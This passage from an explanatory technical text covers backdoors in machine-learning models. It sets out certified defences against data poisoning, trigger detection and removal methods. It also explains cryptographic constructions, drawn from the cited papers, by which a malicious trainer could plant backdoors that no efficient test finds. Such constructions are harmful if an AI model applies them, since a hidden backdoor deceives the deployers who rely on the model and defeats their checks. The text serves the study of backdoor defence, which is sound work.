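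Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is an unsolved problem. A low attack success rate after repair may be temporary, as it was in the Llama models trained to talk like a pirate. The researchers in that experiment could see the backdoor return because they knew the trigger.

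## What can be proved about defending against backdoors?

Most of the defences described so far worked well until someone designed an attack to get around them. A mathematical proof can end this cycle, because it covers every attack within a stated budget, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Such a proof, called a certificate, might guarantee that a model's answer to a particular photograph would stay the same if an attacker added up to 30 examples to the training data. Other proofs show what defenders can't do. The best-known ones show that someone who controls the training can hide a backdoor so well that no practical test will find it.

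### Letting separately trained models vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) obtain certificates by limiting each training example's influence. They split the training data into $k$ parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. Adding or removing one example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

Levine and Feizi assign each example to a part using a hash function, which calculates the part number from the example alone. For pictures, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $k$. If they split the data by list position, with the first 200 examples in the first part and the next 200 in the second, an attacker could change every part by inserting one example at the top of the list and shifting all the others. They also sort the examples in each part and fix the random numbers for training,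 so that each model depends only on its own part.

If $n_c$ models vote for the winning class $c$, the answer is safe against up to

$$\bar{\rho}(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}\{c' < c\}\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or removals. The brackets mean rounding down. The term $\mathbf{1}\{c' < c\}$ is 1 if the rival class has a lower number than the winner and 0 otherwise, because ties go to the class with the lower number.

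Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, with 150 votes for "stop", 90 for "speed limit" and 10 for other signs. Each poisoned example can move at most one vote from "stop" to "speed limit". After 29 such changes, "stop" still leads by 121 to 119, and after 30 the vote is tied at 120. The answer is therefore safe against 30 poisoned examples if "stop" wins ties, and against 29 if it doesn't.

Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes the original and inserts a new version, which may land in a different part. The attacker in the sign-reader example altered 100 photographs, which counts as 200 changes, so "stop" would have to win by about 400 votes to withstand the attack.

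A developer can't count the votes that clean data would have produced, since the data may already contain poison. But the theorem also applies when the starting point is the poisoned data. If the vote is 150 to 90 on the data the developer has, every dataset within 29 changes of it gives the same answer, including the original clean dataset if the attacker made no more than 29 changes.

### The honest answer can still be wrong

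The certificate guarantees only that the prediction is the same as it would have been with unpoisoned training data, including for inputs with a trigger. If a stop sign has a yellow square on it and the attacker has stayed within the budget, the vote gives the same label with or without the poisoning. But that label may be wrong, since models trained on unpoisoned data may also misclassify the sign.

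Let $f$ be the vote after honest training and $f_P$ the vote after an attacker has added a set $P$ of poisoned examples. On an input with the trigger, $f_P$ can be wrong only if $f$ is also wrong or the certificate for that input is too small. Therefore

$$\Pr\big[f_P(\tau(x)) \neq y\big] \;\le\; \Pr\big[f(\tau(x)) \neq y\big] + \Pr\big[\bar{\rho}(\tau(x)) < |P|\big]$$

The first term on the right is the honest model's error rate on a shifted distribution of inputs with the trigger. The second term measures resistance to poisoning. A developer needs both to be small. In the BadNets experiment, an unpoisoned network misclassified 18% of signs with a yellow square. If another 10% of such signs lacked a large enough certificate, the poisoned vote could be wrong on up to 28% of them.

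Here, robustness to distribution shift does help against backdoors, though an ordinary out-of-distribution test would measure the first term only if it included the trigger. The attacker can also choose a trigger that confuses honest models.

Splitting the data makes the first term harder to control, because each model sees only a small share of the examples and therefore few signs with stickers, dirt or snow on them. Suppose that, without any poisoning, the yellow square shifts the vote from 150–90 to 125–115. The answer is still right, but it is now safe against only four or five changes to the training data.

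### How much poison can a vote withstand?

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. They report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and that have a certificate for an attack of a given size. The last column of the table shows the attack size at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood at 50% certified accuracy |
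|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

The result for digits is strong, since 509 insertions are 0.85% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, nine insertions are 0.018% of the training set, far fewer than the 500 or more poisoned images used in many of the attacks in earlier sections. The vote is also much less accurate than an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which classifies about 90% of images correctly.

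More parts don't always help. The certificate is at most $k/2$, which requires every model to agree, so a developer needs many parts to withstand a large attack. But the more parts there are, the fewer examples each model has to learn from. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote was right on only 44.5% of images, so certified accuracy couldn't reach 50% for an attack of any size.

The certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. The developer can then trust the pictures and use all of them, without their labels, to teach every model useful features. On CIFAR-10, a version of the method built for this case guaranteed correct predictions on half of the test pictures even if 392 training labels were changed, and the vote was 89% accurate on clean data. The guarantee doesn't cover the usual backdoor attack, which alters the pictures as well.

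*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs $n$ clean examples to make accurate predictions, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. With 50,000 examples and 1,000 needed per model, $N/n$ is 50, and a vote of 50 models can withstand at most 25 changes. If the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models learn from as few examples as possible. The paper proves the conjecture for several kinds of learning problem, but not in general.

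The conjecture also suggests that clean data can help more with voting than with ordinary training. In the gibberish experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor regardless of how much clean text the model was trained on. With voting, ten times as much data can be split into ten times as many parts of the same size, so the vote can withstand ten times as many poisoned documents.

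This defense would still make a language model much less capable. To withstand 250 inserted documents, a developer would need to split the training data into at least 500 parts, and with exactly 500, all the models would have to agree. The largest model in the gibberish experiment trained on 260 billion tokens, so each part would contain 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, far too few for a useful assistant. It's also unclear how 500 models should vote on a paragraph of text.

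Later work has improved on the basic method:

- *Improved Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* splits the data into smaller pieces and combines copies of them into larger, overlapping training sets.
- *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) also calculates how hard it is to change each model's vote. If every model needs at least three changed labels before its vote moves, an attacker who has to move 30 votes must change at least 90 labels. With models that resist changes in this way, a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than many small ones. The exact calculation works for very wide networks and covers only attacks on labels.
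- *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends voting to networks of connected items, such as people and their friendships. Examples in such data aren't independent, so the method uses a hash that puts each connection in exactly one part.

All these certificates assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples, but an attacker can always publish more on the web. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) instead assumes a limit on how long the attack lasts. Suppose a developer trains one model a month, each on the last two months of data, and takes a majority vote of the latest 12 models. An attack that lasts one month can affect only two of them, however many poisoned pages the attacker publishes. If the vote would have been 9 to 3, the attack can at most change it to 7 to 5, so the prediction stays the same.

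This requires dates that attackers can't forge. If the developer relied on the date when someone first listed a web address, an attacker who bought the domain after it expired could pass off new images as old ones. The older models also have to handle distribution shift. Wang and Feizi tested the idea on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, and most categories appeared in only some months.

### Adding noise during training

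Adding random noise to the training data can also limit an attacker's influence, because a faint trigger makes little difference to data that already contain much stronger noise. In *RAB*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) make many copies of the training set, add different noise to the pictures in each, train a model on every copy and combine the models' predictions by vote.

If $\delta_i$ is the pattern that the attacker adds to the $i$-th of $r$ poisoned pictures, the guarantee holds when

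$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{r} \|\delta_i\|_2^2} < R$$

The limit $R$ depends on the amount of noise and the winning margin in the vote. Under this condition, an input with the trigger gets the same answer as it would if the training pictures contained no trigger patterns. As with partition voting, that answer can still be wrong.

The limits are small in practice. Levine and Feizi note that the largest reported certificate for a task with 13,007 digit images was $R = 2$, where 1 is the difference between a black pixel and a white one. If the trigger turns one black pixel white, each poisoned image adds 1 to the sum, so the certificate covers at most three images. If the trigger changes the pixel by only a tenth as much, it covers 399. They add that the method covers only attacks that leave the labels correct.

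Differential privacy provides a related guarantee, though researchers developed it to protect people's personal data. A randomised training procedure $M$ is differentially private if adding or removing one example hardly changes the probability of any outcome $B$:

$$\Pr[M(X) \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(X') \in B] + \delta$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are datasets that differ in one example, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers. The usual way to train a neural network with this property is DP-SGD. At each step, it picks a random batch of examples, limits how much each one can contribute to the weight update, and adds random noise to the total.

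To see why this helps against poisoning, suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $\delta$ is zero, and honest training produces a model that answers "stop" 90% of the time. The chance of some other answer is 10%, and each poisoned example can multiply that chance by at most $e^{0.1}$. After 16 poisoned examples it is at most $0.1 \times e^{1.6}$, or 49.5%, so "stop" is still the most likely answer. With 17, the bound rises above 50%, so "stop" is no longer guaranteed to be the most likely answer.

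These guarantees concern changes to the training data. A certificate against the whole backdoor attack should cover both the poison and the trigger, so that

$$f_P(\tau(x)) = f(x)$$

This claim is stronger than the earlier ones because it compares the poisoned model's prediction for a sign with a sticker to the prediction of a model trained on clean data for the same sign without the sticker. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) proves guarantees of this kind by combining either private training or partition voting with random noise added to the test image.

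Suppose 100 models, each trained on a separate part of the training data, classify many noisy copies of a photograph, and 90% of all their answers are "stop". An attacker can corrupt 10 of the models through their training data and change the photograph by up to half the standard deviation of the noise. In the worst case, those 10 models always answered "stop" before they were corrupted and never do afterward. The other 90 models then answered "stop" 88.9% of the time (80/90), and changing the photograph can lower this rate to 76.4% at worst. Since these models give 90% of all answers, "stop" keeps at least about 69% of the total and remains the majority answer.

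*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* reports experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one MNIST test, the certificate allowed a change of length 0.2 to the test image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the single bright pixel that Gu and colleagues used as a trigger has a length of 1, so this certificate would not cover it. Certifying DP-SGD also requires training many models, and the noise lowers accuracy. The paper also corrects an earlier privacy-based analysis that did not fully account for how an attacker's influence grows with the number of poisoned examples, so published certificates can contain mistakes.

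A developer who doesn't want to change the training method can in principle calculate whether any allowed attack would succeed. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) formulates this calculation as an optimisation problem for ordinary training. The method gives a certificate exactly when no allowed attack would succeed.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

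The certificates so far protect developers who run the training themselves. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses methods from cryptography to prove that a customer who pays someone else to train a model is in a much weaker position.

They give the example of a bank that outsources the training of a model for approving loans. The trainer hides a backdoor in the model, then charges loan applicants to tell each of them how to change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan. The bank wants to find out whether its model has a backdoor.

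One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The trainer takes an ordinary model $h$ and adds a signature checker. The checker treats most of the input as a message $m$ and the least significant digits as a possible signature $s$:

$$\tilde{h}(m, s) = \begin{cases} \text{the trainer's chosen answer} & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(m, s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

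Goldwasser and colleagues proved that without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which $\tilde{h}$ and $h$ differ. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If signatures are 256 bits long and each message has only one valid signature, a random guess is right about once in $10^{77}$ attempts.

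This applies to every test that only gives the model inputs and looks at its answers, including OOD tests and worst-case searches. The chance $Q(T)$ of drawing an input with the trigger limits how much a backdoor can change a test score. Here, $Q(T)$ is practically zero for every distribution $Q$ that a tester can sample from, because otherwise the tester could find a trigger efficiently by sampling.

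Even seeing a few triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make another, because each message needs its own signature. A tester who can read the weights still can't find a trigger, but may recognise the signature checker and conclude that something is wrong.

Another of their constructions hides the backdoor from someone who can read all the weights. It works for a network with one hidden layer that multiplies the input by random numbers $g_i$, takes cosines, and then learns a weight $w_i$ for each:

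$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The trainer runs the normal training algorithm on the customer's own data but chooses the "random" numbers dishonestly. They look random, but adding a certain secret vector to any input shifts every cosine in the model by about half a cycle. This reverses each cosine's sign, for example from $\cos(2\pi \times 0.1) = 0.81$ to $\cos(2\pi \times 0.6) = -0.81$, which flips the model's answer. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are too hard even for quantum computers. Methods such as spectral signatures therefore can't detect this backdoor.

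One weakness of this construction is that anyone who sees the secret vector can add it to any other input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that people without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples that work better than the backdoor, so the key gives the trainer no real advantage.

Customers can't rely on further training to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network, with one added layer, so that it gives the same outputs but no amount of gradient descent changes its weights. A customer would probably notice that training had no effect, but this alone wouldn't reveal a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor in the cosine network can survive further training.

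A customer could instead ask the trainer to prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training algorithm. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, since the dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by changing only those. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and it helps little if the customer relies on the trainer to choose the algorithm.

### Weights that look honest even with unlimited computing power

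Cryptographic hiding fails if the tester has enough computing power. The July 2026 result of Bogdanov and colleagues goes further by producing weights that are nearly indistinguishable from honest ones for any test, however long it runs. It applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix $A$ of random numbers that stays fixed during training and compresses $n$ inputs into a much smaller number, $m$.
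- In the remaining layers, a small change in the input can't cause a very large change in the output, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

The backdoor is also unusual because it makes two inputs that are far apart produce almost the same output, whereas the backdoors described so far make two similar inputs, such as a stop sign with and without a sticker, produce different answers. A dishonest trainer might use this backdoor to make a face-recognition system match pictures that it should tell apart.

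The trainer picks a secret vector $z$ whose entries are all 1 or $-1$, then chooses random rows for $A$ that are almost at right angles to it. For example, take $z = (1, -1, 1, 1)$ and the row $(0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 0.4)$. Their dot product is $0.5 - 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0$, so adding $z$ to an input doesn't change this row's output. The inputs $(3, 5, 2, 7)$ and $(4, 4, 3, 8)$, which differ by $z$, both give 10.9. If every row has nearly this property, the later layers receive almost the same numbers for $x$ and $x + z$. Adding $z$ once changes each entry by only 1, but because the first layer is linear, the trainer can add it many times and still get a similar output.

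Bogdanov and colleagues proved that the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored weights is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, where the first layer compresses $n$ inputs to $m$ numbers. This distance limits how well any test can tell the two kinds of model apart. If the layer compresses 10,000 inputs to 100 numbers, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.1. At a distance of 0.1, a tester given one of the two models at random could identify it correctly at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

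They also measure how much the secret is worth. The strength of a backdoor compares the closest pair of outputs that anyone can efficiently find without $z$ with the closeness that $z$ guarantees. It grows roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

and shrinks if the later layers distort distances a lot. In the same example, $2^{n/m}$ is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, and $\sqrt{nm}$ is 1,000. The trainer can therefore produce pairs that are closer by a factor of roughly $10^{27}$. This part of the proof again assumes that lattice problems are hard, because with unlimited computing power a tester could try every possible $z$.

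Many networks don't meet these conditions. Developers usually train the first layer along with the others, for example, and many common layers discard information in a way that breaks the second condition. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction that hides backdoors in language models, but it is far too inefficient to use, and even its models without backdoors must contain deliberately scrambled code. A company could also use the secret vector legitimately, by revealing it to prove that it trained a particular model.

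Both papers assume a malicious trainer who inserts a signature checker or picks the network's random numbers. Someone who only supplies poisoned data can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because methods such as spectral signatures find traces of them. The farm photographs of Khaddaj and colleagues show a different limit, since honest and poisoned data can be identical.

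### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't find the backdoor in advance may still recognise a triggered input when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible by defining a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and a clean model $f$, which answers 0 or 1.
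2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$, a single input drawn from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model $f^*$ that gives the wrong answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The attacker can change the model in any way, not just through poisoned data. But the attacker can't choose the trigger, which is drawn from the ordinary input distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A stop sign with an unusual yellow square could be a trigger in this game only if such signs were part of $\mathcal{D}$.

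Christiano and colleagues show why the trigger $x^*$ must be chosen at random, and only after the attacker has chosen the clean model. Suppose every allowed model answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could see $x^*$ before choosing either model, they could choose a clean model that answers 1 on $x^*$ and a backdoored model that answers 1 on some other input. The defender would then see the model answer 0 on the given input whether it was clean or backdoored, and could only guess which it was.

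Under the rules of the game, a defender with unlimited computing power can do well if the models are simple enough. The measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the allowed models can produce every possible combination of answers. Rules that divide a plane with a straight line have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can separate three points in every possible way but not four. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is

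$$\max\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC} \cdot \varepsilon)\Big)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a constant factor.

To win, the defender collects a batch of random inputs, labels them with the suspect model, and uses the labeled batch to predict the label of the input being checked. If $\varepsilon$ is tiny, most batches contain no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so the prediction usually matches the clean model's output. The defender repeats this with new batches and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect model's output.

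In the proof, the chance of a mistake is at most about $15 \times \mathrm{VC} \times \varepsilon$, given enough batches. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, the bound is 1.5%. Each batch needs about 200,000 inputs, and the proof uses up to a few thousand batches, so checking one input could take hundreds of millions of labelled examples. The prediction method also takes exponential time. A large neural network can have a VC dimension in the billions, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be far below one in 15 billion for the bound to be useful.

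An efficient defender can use the same strategy whenever an efficient learning method exists for the type of model. For some types of model, defence is easier than learning. Christiano and colleagues give the example of decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If all inputs are equally likely, an input reaches a particular answer after 20 questions with probability $2^{-20}$, so in a tree with 1,000 possible answers, at most 0.1% of inputs need 20 questions or more.

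If the attacker changes the tree's output on fewer than one in $2^{40}$ inputs, the clean and backdoored trees must together use at least 40 questions to classify the trigger, so at least one of them uses 20 or more. This is rarely the clean tree, because the trigger is chosen at random. The defender can therefore flag any input that needs 20 or more questions, and will be wrong at most about 0.1% of the time. This check takes no longer than running the tree once.

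No efficient defence exists for models that can be arbitrary computer programs of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a cryptographic tool that rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. The attacker starts with a program whose answers look random and changes its answer on a single input, the trigger. Obfuscation hides the change, and because the other answers look random, they don't reveal the original answer on the trigger. An efficient defender can therefore do hardly any better than guess, though a defender with unlimited time could still succeed.

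This is a worst-case result about all programs of a given size. It doesn't show that ordinary training would ever produce such a program, but a malicious trainer could build one.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove a backdoor, whether or not anyone can detect it, to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

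Their starting point is an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at some maximum, but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

$$(x + u) + (y - u)$$

using $P$ for all three operations. Each operation involves random-looking numbers, so it is right 85% of the time, and all three are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with different values of $u$ and takes the most common result, the chance of an error falls to about 1%. Even if someone had planted a wrong answer for one particular sum, it would hardly matter, because the user almost never asks for that sum directly.

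Something similar works for a machine-learning model if the true labels follow a simple enough rule. Suppose the rule is close to linear, and the customer doesn't trust the model's answer at position 5 on a line. If the answers at positions 1 and 3 are 10 and 16, the answer at position 5 should be about 22, whatever the model outputs there. The actual method picks random sets of inputs that each look like ordinary data but together determine the answer. It estimates the answer from the model's outputs on each set, then combines the estimates. A backdoor that affects only a tiny share of inputs is unlikely to affect many of these estimates.

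This differs from the method behind some certificates, which is to make noisy copies of an input and take a vote of the model's answers. The copies all lie close to the original, so a malicious trainer can corrupt the answers in that whole neighbourhood with hardly any effect on overall accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in their 2022 paper that averaging over noisy copies blocks backdoors whose triggers are much smaller than the noise. But a trainer who knows how much noise the customer will add can choose a larger trigger.

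The method based on random inputs also covers an attack that Christiano and colleagues leave out. In their game, the attacker chooses the input distribution, but the trigger is picked at random. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) instead let the attacker choose any trigger but not the input distribution, which is closer to the yellow square example. To use the method, the customer needs only the model's answers, not its weights, and doesn't have to trust the model.

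The guarantees from Goldwasser and colleagues depend on a strong assumption about how labels relate to inputs. Their methods work when labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, or when they follow some kinds of rules on yes-or-no data, such as shallow decision trees. The methods can produce an entire clean model for the yes-or-no rules, but they correct one answer at a time for linear and polynomial functions. Whether a photograph shows a stop sign isn't close to a linear function of its pixels, and nobody knows a simple way to work out the answer for one photograph from the answers for random others. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that this approach could eventually work for real models.
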